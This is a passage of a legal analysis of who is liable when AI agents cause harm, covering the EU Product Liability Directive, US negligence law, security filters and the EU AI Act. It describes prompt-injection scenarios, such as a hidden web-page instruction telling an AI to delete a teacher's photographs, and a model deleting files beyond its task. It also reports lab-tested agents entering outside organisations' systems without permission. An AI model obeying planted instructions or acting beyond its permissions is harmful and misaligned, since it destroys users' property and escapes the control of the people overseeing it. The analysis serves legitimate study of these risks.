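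The argument about volunteers is also less convincing for a foundation with paid staff and backing from some of the world's richest technology companies. Such a foundation could probably afford some insurance. Removing its exemption because of its sponsors would discourage the funding that makes the software safer, but negligence law already allows for a duty of care that rises with a project's resources, regardless of where the money came from.

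Under Article 8(5) of the Directive, member states may, but need not, use existing compensation schemes or create new ones for people who cannot recover damages because nobody is liable under the Directive. These schemes should preferably not use public money. Article 8(5) may not cover victims of exempt software, since Article 2(2) excludes that software from the Directive altogether.

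## When the model provider is liable

The open-source exemption for a framework does not cover the model a user connects to it. If a charity gives away the framework and a company sells access to the model, that company may be the only business an injured person can pursue under the Product Liability Directive.

Suppose a retired teacher in Lyon asks an agent to sort 20 years of family photographs. One folder contains a web page she once saved, with a hidden instruction for any AI to delete everything. The model follows the instruction, the agent deletes the photographs, and a specialist charges €900 to recover them. The Directive covers this kind of loss, assuming the framework and the model were both released in 2027.

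### Component, service or product

Under Article 4(4), a component is any item or "related service" that forms part of a product or connects to it. A related service is a digital service without which the product could not perform at least one of its functions. One example in recital 17 is a voice assistant for controlling appliances. A hosted model easily fits this definition, because an agent cannot plan without a model. Downloaded weights also count as a component, since a component can be intangible.

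It is less clear whether a model is also a product in its own right. Under recital 17, the Directive does not apply to services as such, so a provider could argue that it sells a service that answers requests. The teacher seems to have the better argument, which is that the service consists of running software for her, and that software in the cloud counts as a product under recital 13.

The provider might also argue that a model only produces text, and that information is not a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held that an Austrian newspaper was not a defective product, even though it had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes, and a reader who did so had a toxic reaction. But that reader could decide whether to follow the advice, while a framework may run a model's reply as a command before any human sees it. This makes the model more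 like the control software in a machine. No court has decided this point for AI models.

### Who connected the model

Article 8(1)(b) makes the manufacturer of a defective component liable if the component made the whole product defective and became part of it "within the manufacturer's control". Here, "the manufacturer" means the manufacturer of the whole product, in this case the company behind the framework. Under Article 4(5), that company has control if it connects the component itself, or authorises or consents to somebody else doing so.

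Under Recital 18, a manufacturer does not consent merely by making a connection technically possible, recommending certain brands or failing to forbid others. It does have control over a service that it presents as part of its product, even if another company supplies the service. In Recital 50's example, a company presents its smart television as including a video app, but buyers have to download the app from another company's website. The television's maker is liable for defects in the app, alongside the app's maker.

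If the user connects a component outside the manufacturer's control, recital 36 still allows a claim against the component's maker, but only if the component is itself a product. If a company supplies the teacher's framework commercially, the results for her would probably be as follows.

| Set-up | Is the framework company liable for defects in the model? | When is the model provider liable for them? |
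|---|---|---|
| A hosted model that the framework uses by default | Yes | As the maker of a component, even if the model is not a product in its own right |
| A hosted model that she chose | Probably not | Only if the hosted model is itself a product |
| Open weights that she downloaded and runs at home | Probably not | Only if the weights are a product and the open-source exemption does not apply |

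If the framework connects to one provider's model by default, the framework company has made the connection. A menu of ten providers with a star beside one looks more like a recommendation. A setup page that preselects one provider but asks the user to confirm falls between the two, and in that case a court might look at how the company advertises the agent.

When the teacher picks the model herself, the framework company must still make its own software reasonably safe with the models people are likely to use. But her claim over the model depends on whether the model is a product. If courts treated hosted models only as services, she would lose that claim just because she chose from a menu instead of accepting the default. That strange result is a good reason to treat hosted models as products.

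The same difficulty arises if the framework is exempt, as OpenClaw probably is. The Directive does not apply to the framework, so the provider could argue that the model is not a component of any product. The teacher would again have to show that the model is itself a product. If she succeeded, the provider might have to pay for the whole loss even if the framework contributed to it, because under Article 13(1) a third party's act does not reduce a manufacturer's liability.

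Choosing the model can occasionally help the user's claim. Article 6(1)(b) excludes compensation for damage to a product caused by a component that the product's manufacturer built in. If a robot vacuum's built-in model steers it down the stairs, the owner cannot claim the price of the vacuum under the Directive. If she had connected the model herself, outside the manufacturer's control, the vacuum would count as her other property, and the model provider might have to pay for it.

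### Weights that run at home

A model with open weights may not count as open-source software, because many providers withhold the training data and some licences forbid particular uses. A court would have to decide whether such a release qualifies for the exemption.

The release must also be non-commercial. A university that publishes weights for research would probably qualify, but a company that publishes them to attract customers to its paid hosted version probably would not.

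The copy on the teacher's laptop may also differ from the one the provider released. Volunteers often compress models to fit on ordinary computers, and some people retrain them to remove refusals. If compression made the model more likely to follow planted instructions, the original provider could blame the volunteer, who may be exempt. The teacher might then have no claim against anyone under the Directive.

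Her position would be better if a cloud company ran the open model and sold her access to it. If the company offered the model under its own name, it would probably count as the manufacturer. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that the leading AI labs are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, but that companies hosting or deploying models may deserve a share when their choices contribute to the harm.

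### What a defect in a model looks like

A general-purpose model has no single task by which to judge its safety, since people may use the same model to write a wedding speech and to operate a bank account. The safety they can expect therefore depends partly on what the provider says the model is for. A company that advertises its model for unattended agents invites higher expectations than one that offers it for drafting text.

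People cannot expect a model never to obey planted instructions. If a model resists 99% of attempts and a thief sends an agent 200 emails, each using a different trick, the chance that at least one will work is about 87%, assuming the attempts are independent. Even a good model therefore needs a framework that limits the damage. The teacher would have a stronger case if a crude, well-known trick worked on her model but not on most competing models. The existence of a better model could help show what safety was achievable, although under Article 7(3) it does not prove a defect.

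When an agent ignores a stop command, the fault is usually in the framework, because the framework can end a task by no longer sending requests to the model or carrying out its replies. The model provider would be more exposed to liability if it ran the whole agent on its own servers and its stop button did not work.

The strongest claims against providers may involve models that exceed their task. Suppose the teacher asks only for more disk space, and the model issues a command to delete her photographs because they are the largest files. Nobody planted an instruction, and the framework correctly carried out the model's command. The provider could argue that she gave the agent permission to delete files. But people who ask for more space generally expect to lose temporary files, not family photographs, and the provider's training influenced which files the model chose.

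One successful claim could help many other claimants. Recital 30 allows a court to find a product defective without examining the individual item if it belongs to the same production series as a product already proven defective. Courts might not extend this to AI models, because the recital is mainly about especially risky products such as life-sustaining medical devices. One argument for extending it is that copies of one model version are more alike than two pacemakers from the same factory.

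### The provider's defences

The most useful defence for a component maker is Article 11(1)(f), which applies if the provider proves that the agent's defect is attributable to the framework's design or to instructions from the framework company. For example, if the framework sent the saved web page to the model as if the teacher had written it, even an excellent model could not tell her instructions from a stranger's.

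The provider can use this defence only if the teacher sues it as a component maker. If she sues it as the manufacturer of a separate product, it would argue instead that the model was not defective. The evidence might be the same, but the burden of proof would differ. To use the defence, the provider has to prove that the framework's design was to blame, whereas the teacher has to prove that the model was defective, with some help from the Directive's presumptions.

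A provider can also avoid liability under Article 11(1)(c) by showing that the defect probably arose after it released the model. This defence rarely helps the provider of a hosted model, because Article 11(2) removes it when the defect comes from software or updates within the manufacturer's control. If an update in May makes the model more likely to delete files, the provider cannot avoid liability by showing that the model was safe in January.

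The defence is stronger for downloaded weights, which the provider cannot change on somebody else's computer. If the provider publishes a corrected version, a claimant might argue that it can still supply updates and so still has control. The provider would answer that users have to find and install the new version themselves, and it is unclear from the text which argument is right.

Finally, Article 11(1)(e) protects a provider if nobody could have discovered the defect. Recital 52 refers to the most advanced knowledge accessible, so the provider's own knowledge does not matter. For a hosted model, the relevant period lasts as long as the provider controls the model, so research published after the launch can count against the provider.

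A provider might argue that it knew about planted instructions in general but could not have discovered the particular trick that worked. Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected a similar argument in 1995, in a case about an exploding mineral-water bottle decided under the old rules. The bottler could not detect the tiny flaw in that bottle, but the industry knew that bottles could have such flaws. The defence covers only dangers that nobody could have known about, so a known danger falls outside it even if nobody can fully prevent it. If courts apply the same reasoning to models, prompt injection is too well known for this defence to work. The teacher would still have to prove that obeying the planted text made the model defective.

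### Negligence and the power to cut off access

In the US, claimants would probably have to show that the provider was careless in testing, releasing, monitoring or safeguarding its model, according to Axios. This is hard to show while companies and experts are still working out which AI safety practices are reasonable.

Foreseeability may be easier to prove. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) argues that published incidents have made it foreseeable that agents will exceed their instructions and take irreversible actions. The paper is mainly about organisations that deploy agents, but its argument applies at least as well to providers, which usually know more about their models' failures. A claimant would still have to identify a reasonable precaution that the provider failed to take.

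As a precaution, a provider could monitor how people use its hosted model and suspend dangerous accounts. American law does not generally require anyone to control another person's conduct, but there are exceptions. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that therapists may have to take reasonable care to protect someone whom their patient threatens. British Columbia is making a related argument against OpenAI over a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), the province alleges that OpenAI could have prevented the shooting by warning police about the shooter's use of ChatGPT.

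A broad duty based only on the provider's ability to monitor would be hard to justify. A command to delete a folder looks the same whether or not the user wants it deleted, and the provider may not know what else is on the computer. If more monitoring always meant more liability, providers would also have a reason to monitor less.

Actual knowledge is a better basis for a duty. Suppose a gym tells a provider that an agent on a particular account is cancelling other members' bookings, and the provider does nothing for a week. Suspending the account would have taken little effort, and the provider could no longer claim not to know about the harm.

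Providers of open weights cannot suspend users, so their last real chance to prevent harm is before they publish the weights. A court could therefore reasonably expect them to do more testing before release.

### Restrictions on outside frameworks

Providers of hosted models have already used their control to restrict frameworks like OpenClaw, although the disputes have been partly about money. Invidious Musings' *[PSA] Anthropic's Method to Losing Goodwill in a Few Easy Steps* (2026), a blog post from July, complains that Anthropic's cheaper Claude subscription is meant only for the company's own tools. When the blogger connected the subscription to Pi, another developer's framework, they saw a notice that Anthropic would charge extra for third-party use by the token, a small unit of text, instead of counting it towards the subscription. OpenClaw is also a third-party framework, so the policy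 as described in the notice would cover its users too.

The notice is about billing and does not mention safety, but it could still matter in a lawsuit, because a provider that can recognise outside frameworks and charge for them cannot easily claim it never expected people to use its model this way. A provider that banned these frameworks in its terms of service would have a better argument, but a court might still find the use foreseeable if the provider knew thousands of people were ignoring the ban.

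A provider can also cause harm by cutting off access, for example by suspending an account while an agent is using the provider's model to control an elderly man's heating. Under Recital 17, a product that relies on an internet connection may be defective if it becomes unsafe when the connection fails. By the same reasoning, the heating system should return to a safe temperature if the model stops responding. A provider that knows about such a use might also have to give notice before suspending the account, unless the agent is an immediate danger to others.

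### When a lab runs its own agents

In incidents that became public in mid-2026, AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing entered other organisations' computer systems without permission. Stan (2026) wrote in August, in *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?*, that nobody could yet say who was liable. Liability is also unclear in many incidents involving users' agents, but it was easier to assign in these cases because the labs were running the agents themselves.

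The lawsuits concern OpenAI's agents, which attacked Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models and datasets, in July. On 29 September, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI Group PBC and the OpenAI Foundation in San Francisco Superior Court. As Bot Mutiny reports, LASST alleges that OpenAI broke California's computer-crime law. The group wants a court order against further unauthorised access but is not asking for damages. OpenAI called the lawsuit "completely without merit".

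LASST was not the victim of the attack, so it is suing under California's Unfair Competition Law, which requires private claimants to have lost money or property. It says its staff diverted dozens of hours from other projects to brief regulators and the public on the incident. This may meet the requirement, because California's Supreme Court held in 2023 that an organisation can count staff time spent responding to a threat to its mission as such a loss.

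LASST may find it harder to prove that OpenAI acted "knowingly", as the computer-crime law requires. LASST relies on AB 316 to stop OpenAI from blaming the agents' autonomy, but AB 316 does not remove the need to prove knowledge. According to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*, LASST alleges that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were out of control. OpenAI could reply that it did not know they were inside Hugging Face's systems.

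California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, chose claims that depend less on this point. On 16 November, he filed *People of the State of California v. OpenAI Foundation* in the same court, against the same two organisations and up to 100 unnamed defendants. The state's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges unfair competition and a public nuisance. It argues that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous, tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and left out safeguards that it puts in its public models.

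The state also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public. It alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). The state also accuses the company of obstructing its investigation (Johnson, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, 2026).

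OpenAI responded that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" (Stanciuc, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*). Anthropic did disclose that Claude had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing (CBS News, *Anthropic reveals Claude "gained unauthorized access" to "real-world systems" during testing*). But a company cannot normally defend itself by showing that a competitor did something similar.

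California is seeking court orders, restitution, the surrender of profits, and penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If the court counted 80 losses of control as one violation each, the penalties for the two named defendants would total $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. If it instead counted a misleading statement as a separate violation for each of a million users, each defendant could face up to $2.5 billion.

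Both cases are at an early stage, with no ruling yet on whether OpenAI broke the law. Blycha and colleagues see California's case as a test of whether providers' safeguards are adequate. The case may not fully settle that question, because the court could decide much of it on what OpenAI told the public. A victory for California would also not establish that providers must compensate people harmed by their customers' agents.

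Lopez (2026), in *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work*, points out that the agents belonged to OpenAI, so California knew whom to sue. OpenAI also trained the models, set their tasks, chose the safeguards and controlled the test environment. No outside user could share the blame. Even if a court treats the agents as tools, as the Ninth Circuit treated Perplexity's assistant, OpenAI was using them.

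Suppose a hobbyist's OpenClaw agent, using one of OpenAI's public models, breaks into Hugging Face while looking for a dataset. The hobbyist set the task and the permissions, and the framework supplied the tools. California's allegation about missing safeguards would not apply, because OpenAI supplied the model with its public safeguards in place. To hold OpenAI liable in negligence, Hugging Face would have to show that those safeguards were unreasonably weak, or that OpenAI learned what the agent was doing and failed to act.

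## When a security tool fails to stop the harm

A user who does not trust the model or the framework to prevent a disaster can add a security tool. If the agent does damage anyway, the tool's vendor may also be sued, and its advertising may be evidence against it.

### What the tools promise

Isolation tools run the agent in a closed-off part of the computer, so that a bad command can damage only what is inside. Permission gates block risky actions until a rule or a person allows them. Skill scanners check an add-on for malicious code before the user installs it. Prompt-injection filters, which are often AI models, check emails and web pages for planted instructions before the agent acts on them. Isolation and permission gates can limit the damage even when an attack fools the agent. Scanners and filters have to recognise the attack, and they will sometimes make mistakes.

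NVIDIA's NemoClaw gets its security from a program called OpenShell, which NVIDIA promises will provide isolated sandboxes, "deny-by-default permissions" and full records of what the agent did. OpenShell enforces its rules from outside the agent, so an attacker who uses planted text to take over the agent's planning should not be able to switch them off.

NVIDIA (2026) released NemoClaw in March as an early preview and described it as "not production-ready". NVIDIA's *Overview* (2026) promises security "guardrails" but also instructs users not to run the software in production environments. Programmers use "production" to mean real use as opposed to testing. A hobbyist may not realise that the warning covers an agent that reads her real email.

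The obvious way to judge a scanner or filter is by the share of attacks it misses, but that share is hard to measure in real use. The five malicious skills that Unit 42 found on ClawHub show that the catalogue's scans miss some attacks, but nobody can calculate the share missed without knowing how many malicious skills there were in total. A laboratory test can count every attack, but its result depends on which attacks the testers chose, and criminals keep changing theirs.

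Security tools can fail in three main ways, which lead to different legal claims.

| What goes wrong | Most natural claim | What the injured person has to show |
|---|---|---|
| The tool misses an attack | Defect | The tool was less safe than people could expect, and a sound one would have prevented the damage |
| The tool itself does damage | Defect or negligence | The tool was unsafe, or the vendor was careless in making or updating it |
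| Advertising leads the user to give the agent more access | Misrepresentation | The advertising was false or misleading, the user relied on it, and the extra access led to the loss |

A vendor can also be negligent in missing an attack, for example if it ignores reports that its filter has stopped working.

### How many attacks a filter may miss

Under Article 7(2)(i) of the European Union's Product Liability Directive, a court assessing a product "whose very purpose is to prevent damage" must take into account any failure to fulfil that purpose. Recital 33 gives the example of a smoke alarm. An alarm that fails to sound during a fire can be defective even though it did not cause the fire.

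A prompt-injection filter sold separately clearly fits this rule. NemoClaw is a less clear case because it also installs and runs the agent. A court might apply the rule to OpenShell, which mainly enforces limits, and the ordinary test to the rest of the package.

Suppose Paolo, who lives in Bologna, pays €6 a month for a filter that its vendor launched in 2027. The vendor advertises it as stopping 95% of prompt-injection attacks. Paolo's agent controls his garden sprinklers. A message with hidden instructions gets past the filter, the agent runs the sprinklers all night, and the water ruins €1,400 of furniture in his cellar.

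Even if "any failure" in Article 7(2)(i) means any missed attack, as Paolo could argue, it is only one of many circumstances to consider, and the basic test is still the safety that people are entitled to expect. Buyers of a filter advertised as stopping 95% of attacks should expect some misses. If 20 attacks a year reach Paolo's agent, a filter that performs exactly as advertised will miss one on average, and the chance that it misses at least one is about 64%, assuming the attempts are independent. If every miss proved a defect, anyone who sold an imperfect filter would have to pay for almost every attack that succeeded.

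An imperfect filter can still be very useful. Suppose Paolo's model follows one in ten of the planted instructions that reach it. Without the filter, the chance that at least one of the 20 attacks succeeds is about 88%. With the filter, it falls to about 10%. The actual benefit may be smaller, because an attack that gets past the filter may also be more likely to work on the model.

The better reading is therefore that one miss is evidence of a defect but does not prove it. Paolo would have a stronger case if he could show one of the following:

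- The filter's real success rate was well below 95%. His own experience would not prove this, because even a filter that meets its promise will miss two or more attacks out of 20 about a quarter of the time. If an expert tested it on 200 suitable attacks and it missed 30 instead of the expected 10, bad luck would be a very unlikely explanation.
- The average hid a serious gap. A filter could stop nearly every attack in English and hardly any in Italian, and still reach 95% if the vendor tested it mostly in English.
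- The attack was crude and well known.
- The filter had stopped working without telling him. Many smoke alarms chirp when the battery is low, and a filter that crashes could similarly alert the user or pause the agent.

The comparison with smoke alarms fails in one respect, because criminals can learn to evade a filter. A filter that stopped 95% of attacks in January might stop only 70% by June. Article 11(2)(c) prevents the vendor from arguing that the filter was sound when released if the failure resulted from a lack of safety updates that the vendor could have supplied. Paolo also has good reason to expect the filter to keep up with new attacks, because he pays for it every month.

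No court has applied the protective-product rule, and the Directive does not set an acceptable failure rate. Judges will probably need expert evidence on how well comparable tools perform. They may also have to consider false alarms, because users would soon switch off a filter that blocked every message, even though it would never miss an attack.

### The attacker's crime and the user's settings

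Under the Directive, the fact that a criminal caused the flood does not reduce the vendor's liability if the filter was defective. American negligence law often leads to the same result. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a third person's crime does not shield a defendant from liability if the risk of that crime is what made the defendant's conduct negligent. A vendor that sells protection against attacks can hardly argue that it could not foresee them.

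Paolo would still have to show that a sound filter would have prevented the flood. Similarly, American courts can hold a carmaker liable for the extra injuries that a safer design would have prevented, even if it did not cause the collision.

Reliance on the tool can also establish the link. In 1981 Germany's Federal Court of Justice considered a fungicide that no longer protected apple trees because the fungus had become resistant. The court accepted that the maker of an ineffective product can be liable if users trusted it and so did not use one that worked. The case concerned negligence, not the Directive, but its reasoning suits security tools. If Paolo had turned off approval requests because he trusted the filter, the filter's failure would have left him worse off than if he had never bought it.

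Paolo's own settings could defeat his claim. Suppose he connected the filter to his email but not to his chat app, and the attack came through the chat app. The filter never received the message, so its detection did not fail. The claim might survive if the setup page showed a green "protected" sign for the whole agent. That misleading sign could be a design defect, and Paolo's mistake would be one the vendor should have expected.

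A user may have approved the harmful action through a permission gate. If the gate displayed "Run the sprinklers for eight hours?" and Paolo clicked "yes", it worked as intended. But if it showed him 40 lines of code with the sprinkler command near the end, a court could find that it didn't give him a real choice.

### Tools that do damage themselves

A security tool often needs extensive access to the computer it protects, so its own faults can be serious. In August 2026, NVIDIA fixed a high-severity flaw in NemoClaw after researchers showed that an attacker could exploit the flaw to make lasting changes to the behaviour of the AI model behind the agent (eSecurity Planet, *NVIDIA Patches High-Severity NemoClaw Flaw After Model-Poisoning Demo*, 2026).

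A tool that creates a new danger can be defective under the ordinary test, so the special rule for protective products isn't needed. If a skill scanner mistakes a family's holiday videos for malware and erases them, the family can argue that a safe scanner would have moved suspicious files somewhere they could be recovered. Their claim is simpler than Paolo's because the scanner deleted the files itself.

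The best-known example of a security tool causing damage predates OpenClaw. CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a program that protects business computers from hackers. On 19 July 2024, it released a faulty update that crashed more than 8.5 million Windows computers, according to the complaint that Delta Air Lines (2024) filed in Georgia that October. Part of Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where a fault can crash the whole computer.

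Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights and estimated its direct losses at more than $500 million. It alleged that CrowdStrike would have found the fault by testing the update on even one computer, and should have released the update in stages. Delta also said it had not enabled automatic updates but received this one anyway. Its claims included breach of contract, fraud, gross negligence, computer trespass and strict liability for a defective product. CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta’s Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike* reports that CrowdStrike and Microsoft blamed Delta's slow recovery on outdated computer systems and the airline's refusal of help.

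In May 2025 Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe allowed Delta's claims against CrowdStrike for gross negligence and computer trespass to continue. Gross negligence is a much more serious failure of care than an ordinary mistake. The trespass claim rests on Delta's allegation that CrowdStrike knowingly installed the update without permission. That claim could matter for agents too, because a user who turns off automatic updates may expect to have blocked new detection rules as well as new versions of the program, and new rules can do as much damage as a new version.

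CRN lists the fraud claim as dismissed, but *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights*, a Reuters story published by KSL, reported that a narrower version survived. The passage CRN quotes rejects only claims about statements made before the companies signed their contract in June 2022, so the Reuters account may be more precise.

Ellerbe decided only which claims Delta could try to prove, not whether CrowdStrike was liable. The case will not resolve whether security software is a product under American law, because Delta had already withdrawn its product liability claim. In its report for the quarter ending 30 April 2026, CrowdStrike (2026) said the two sides were still gathering evidence.

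### What the outage means for business customers

Because Delta is a company, it could not have used the new Directive even if the outage had happened in Europe in 2027. Its main protection is its contract, which CrowdStrike's lawyer expects to limit any payment to less than $10 million, under 2% of Delta's estimated losses. Ellerbe was not persuaded by Delta's general arguments for avoiding Georgia's economic loss rule, which could further limit its recovery.

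Insurance may be more useful than a lawsuit. United Airlines filed an insurance claim for its losses from the outage. Insurance Business' *United Airlines says Homesite alone refused to pay its CrowdStrike claim* (2026) reports that United says seven insurers paid and is suing another, Homesite, for its $5 million share. A company that runs OpenClaw should therefore check whether its insurance covers damage caused by a security tool as well as by hackers. CrowdStrike offers some customers a limited warranty for certain costs of a security breach, but a crash caused by a faulty update is not obviously a breach.

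Delta's passengers, who had no contract with CrowdStrike, also lost their lawsuit against the company. A federal judge in Texas dismissed it in June 2025 because federal airline law overrode their claims (Kay, 2025, *CrowdStrike Defeats Air Traveler Class Action Over Mass Outage*). The Fifth Circuit upheld the dismissal in *Del Rio v. CrowdStrike* (2026) with the single word "affirmed". Because the reason was specific to airlines, the result is of little help in predicting how other bystanders' claims would fare.

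Under the Directive, a bystander can have a claim when the business customer has none. If a faulty update to a security tool shut down a hospital's computers and a patient was injured as a result, the patient could claim against the tool's manufacturer, but the hospital could not claim for its lost income. An insurer that paid the patient and took over her legal rights could also bring the claim under Article 5(2)(a).

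Even without a large court award against it, CrowdStrike had about $196 million in expenses from the outage and related matters up to April 2026, after insurance, according to its filings. Such costs give vendors a reason to test updates, but they do not compensate Delta.

### Advertising that encourages wider permissions

A security tool can increase the danger if it makes users overconfident. Suppose a vendor advertises that its tool makes it "safe to let your agent do your banking". A florist who has always made every payment herself buys the tool and then gives her agent access to her savings account. The agent sends €8,000 to a thief. The Directive does not cover the lost money, but she may have a claim for misrepresentation.

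She would have to show that the advertisement was false or misleading and that it persuaded her to give the agent access to the account. The agent's records could help if they show that she did so an hour after installing the tool. Her case would be weaker if she had given the agent access a month before installing the tool.

The wording of a vendor's claim matters. NVIDIA's product page offers "stronger privacy, security, and inference guardrails" for one kind of agent, which is too vague to measure, whereas a claim to stop 95% of attacks can be tested. In September 2026 NVIDIA launched a platform that combines OpenShell with Sentry, a watchdog that runs on separate hardware. According to TechSpot's *Nvidia launches safety platform to stop AI agents going rogue* (2026), the company said the platform could have prevented the Hugging Face hack. This claim is more specific than the first but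 less specific than the second. It refers to a real event, but "could have" allows for the result to depend on the settings, and the claim does not promise to stop the next attack.

A false claim can lead to liability even without intent to deceive, but fraud is harder to prove. Investors who sued CrowdStrike for allegedly misleading them before the outage lost in January 2026. The judge found that they had not adequately alleged a motive to mislead or severe recklessness, according to Bloomberg Government's *CrowdStrike Beats Investor Suit Over Massive Software Outage* (2026). CrowdStrike's *Commitments and Contingencies* confirms that the investors did not appeal and that the judgment is final. Some American states also allow claims for careless misstatements, which would be easier for a customer to prove.

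EU consumer law may help the florist even more. Member states must give consumers remedies for misleading commercial practices, including compensation, which can cover lost money. She could use these remedies if the savings were private and she bought the tool for personal use. If she bought it for her shop, she would probably have to rely on her contract or on national misrepresentation rules.

Regulators can also act before anyone has lost money. In 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission accused Evolv, which makes AI weapon scanners, of exaggerating what they could detect. Evolv settled, agreeing to stop making unsupported claims and to let some schools cancel their contracts. The same approach could work against a vendor that advertises a 95% success rate without a test to support it.

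## What the EU AI Act asks of each party

The EU AI Act assigns duties by role. These roles fit a company that sells a finished agent, but they are harder to apply to a user who assembles an agent from free parts. A business user can also take on a supplier's duties just by changing what the agent is used for.

### Providers and deployers

The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines a provider as a party that develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and supplies it under its own name, whether paid or free. A deployer is a party that uses an AI system under its own authority, unless the use is personal and non-professional. Most agents run on a general-purpose model, which can do many different tasks and which other companies can build into their own systems.

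Nannini and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that when an agent is built on another company's model, both the model and the agent are regulated, and they can have different providers.

| Party | Probable role | Main duties in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Provider of a general-purpose model | Document the model, inform companies that build on it, respect copyright and summarise the training content; manage systemic risks if the model is among the most powerful |
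| Company selling a finished agent | Provider of an AI system | Avoid prohibited practices; make sure people know they are dealing with AI; mark generated content |
| Maintainers of a free framework | Uncertain | Often none |
| Security vendor | Provider of an AI system, if the tool itself uses AI | The same as for other AI systems, though few matter for a filter |
| Business user | Deployer, and sometimes provider | Help staff learn about AI; disclose deepfakes and some published AI text |
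| Private user | Usually neither | None as a deployer |

The maintainers' role is uncertain because a framework without a model may not be an AI system. The Act's definition requires a system to infer from its input how to produce an output, and in an agent the model does the inferring. Even if the framework qualifies, the Act's open-source exemption may cover it.

Private users are not deployers under the Act. Article 3(4) leaves them out of the definition, and Article 2(10), which appears in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), also exempts people engaged in a "purely personal non-professional activity" from deployers' duties. Andrew, whose agent removed a stranger from a gym's waitlist, would have had no deployer's duties even if he had lived in the EU instead of Australia. The self-employed translator is a deployer when her agent pays her suppliers, but she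 has few duties because paying bills is not a high-risk use. Deployer status does not determine who compensates a victim, since a private user can be negligent without being a deployer.

### What applies now and what the EU postponed

The Act's strictest duties concern high-risk systems. In July 2026 the EU postponed these duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets the new dates.

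| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight prohibitions, including harmful manipulation; duties on AI literacy |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties; most enforcement powers |
| December 2026 | Marking of AI-generated content by systems launched before August (from 2 December); a ninth prohibition, on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent or child abuse material |
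| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for uses such as hiring and credit, originally due on 2 August 2026 |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, originally due on 2 August 2027 |

A high-risk system already on the market when its rules start to apply does not have to meet them unless its design later changes significantly. This condition is easier to apply to a machine that leaves the factory in its final form than to an agent, which may get a new model or skill every month. It is unclear which of these changes would count as significant.

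The transparency duties could already affect disputes over agents. Providers must design systems that interact directly with people to tell them they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. According to the law firm Stephenson Harwood, the Commission's guidelines list AI agents as an example of such systems and require the disclosure no later than the first contact. This could help users like Heyneman, whose case would have been stronger if the agent had told the Davos organisers it was an AI.

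The July amendments also weakened the AI literacy duty. Companies must still take steps to help their staff understand AI, but they do not have to guarantee that any employee reaches a particular level of AI literacy.

The Commission questioned model providers first. In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the start of this process. By late November, the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*), though being questioned does not mean that either company broke the rules.

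A user who retrains a downloaded model could in theory become a model provider too. Under the Commission's guidelines, this happens when the retraining uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original model. According to the law firm Freshfields, if nobody knows or can estimate that amount, the threshold for an ordinary model is a third of 10²³ calculations. A home computer that manages 100 trillion useful calculations a second would need more than ten years to reach it.

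### An agent with no fixed purpose

Whether a system is high-risk depends largely on its intended purpose, meaning the use its provider describes in the instructions, advertising and technical documents. A program that sorts CVs has an obvious purpose, but a general agent might both book train tickets and rank job applicants, and its maker cannot measure how accurate it is at every task.

The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* concludes that the existing definitions of AI systems and models are "sufficient to cover AI agents", though it calls the Commission's thinking on agents preliminary.

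In May 2026, the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* proposed classifying a general system as high-risk if its provider presents it as useful for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising promotes them. The law firm Arthur Cox adds that, under the draft, authorities would assess linked agents as a whole, and that a system can be high-risk before anyone has used it for a high-risk task.

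The draft is not binding, and businesses could suggest changes until 23 July, according to Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026). In June, CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) noted that the Commission's AI Office was also preparing guidelines on how duties pass between companies.

The draft would stop suppliers from advertising an agent for use in hiring while denying responsibility for it. But a supplier that mentions hiring only to forbid it can avoid the high-risk duties, which may then fall on a customer who ignores the ban.

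### How a bakery becomes a provider

Suppose Marta owns six bakeries in Kraków and uses an agent to order flour and plan shifts. In January 2028 she receives 200 applications for a manager's job. She tells the agent to score them and send rejections to everyone outside the top ten.

The Act lists recruitment as a high-risk use. It makes an exception for minor tasks, but not when the system profiles people, and scoring applicants on their work history almost certainly counts as profiling. Under Article 25(1)(c), anyone who changes an AI system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes over the provider's duties. Whether Marta has done this depends on how she got the agent.

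| How Marta got the agent | Probable provider of the hiring system | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A company sold it to her and consistently excluded hiring | Marta | She gave it a new, high-risk purpose |
| A company advertised it for any office task | The company, if the draft guidelines are right | It was already high-risk when she bought it |
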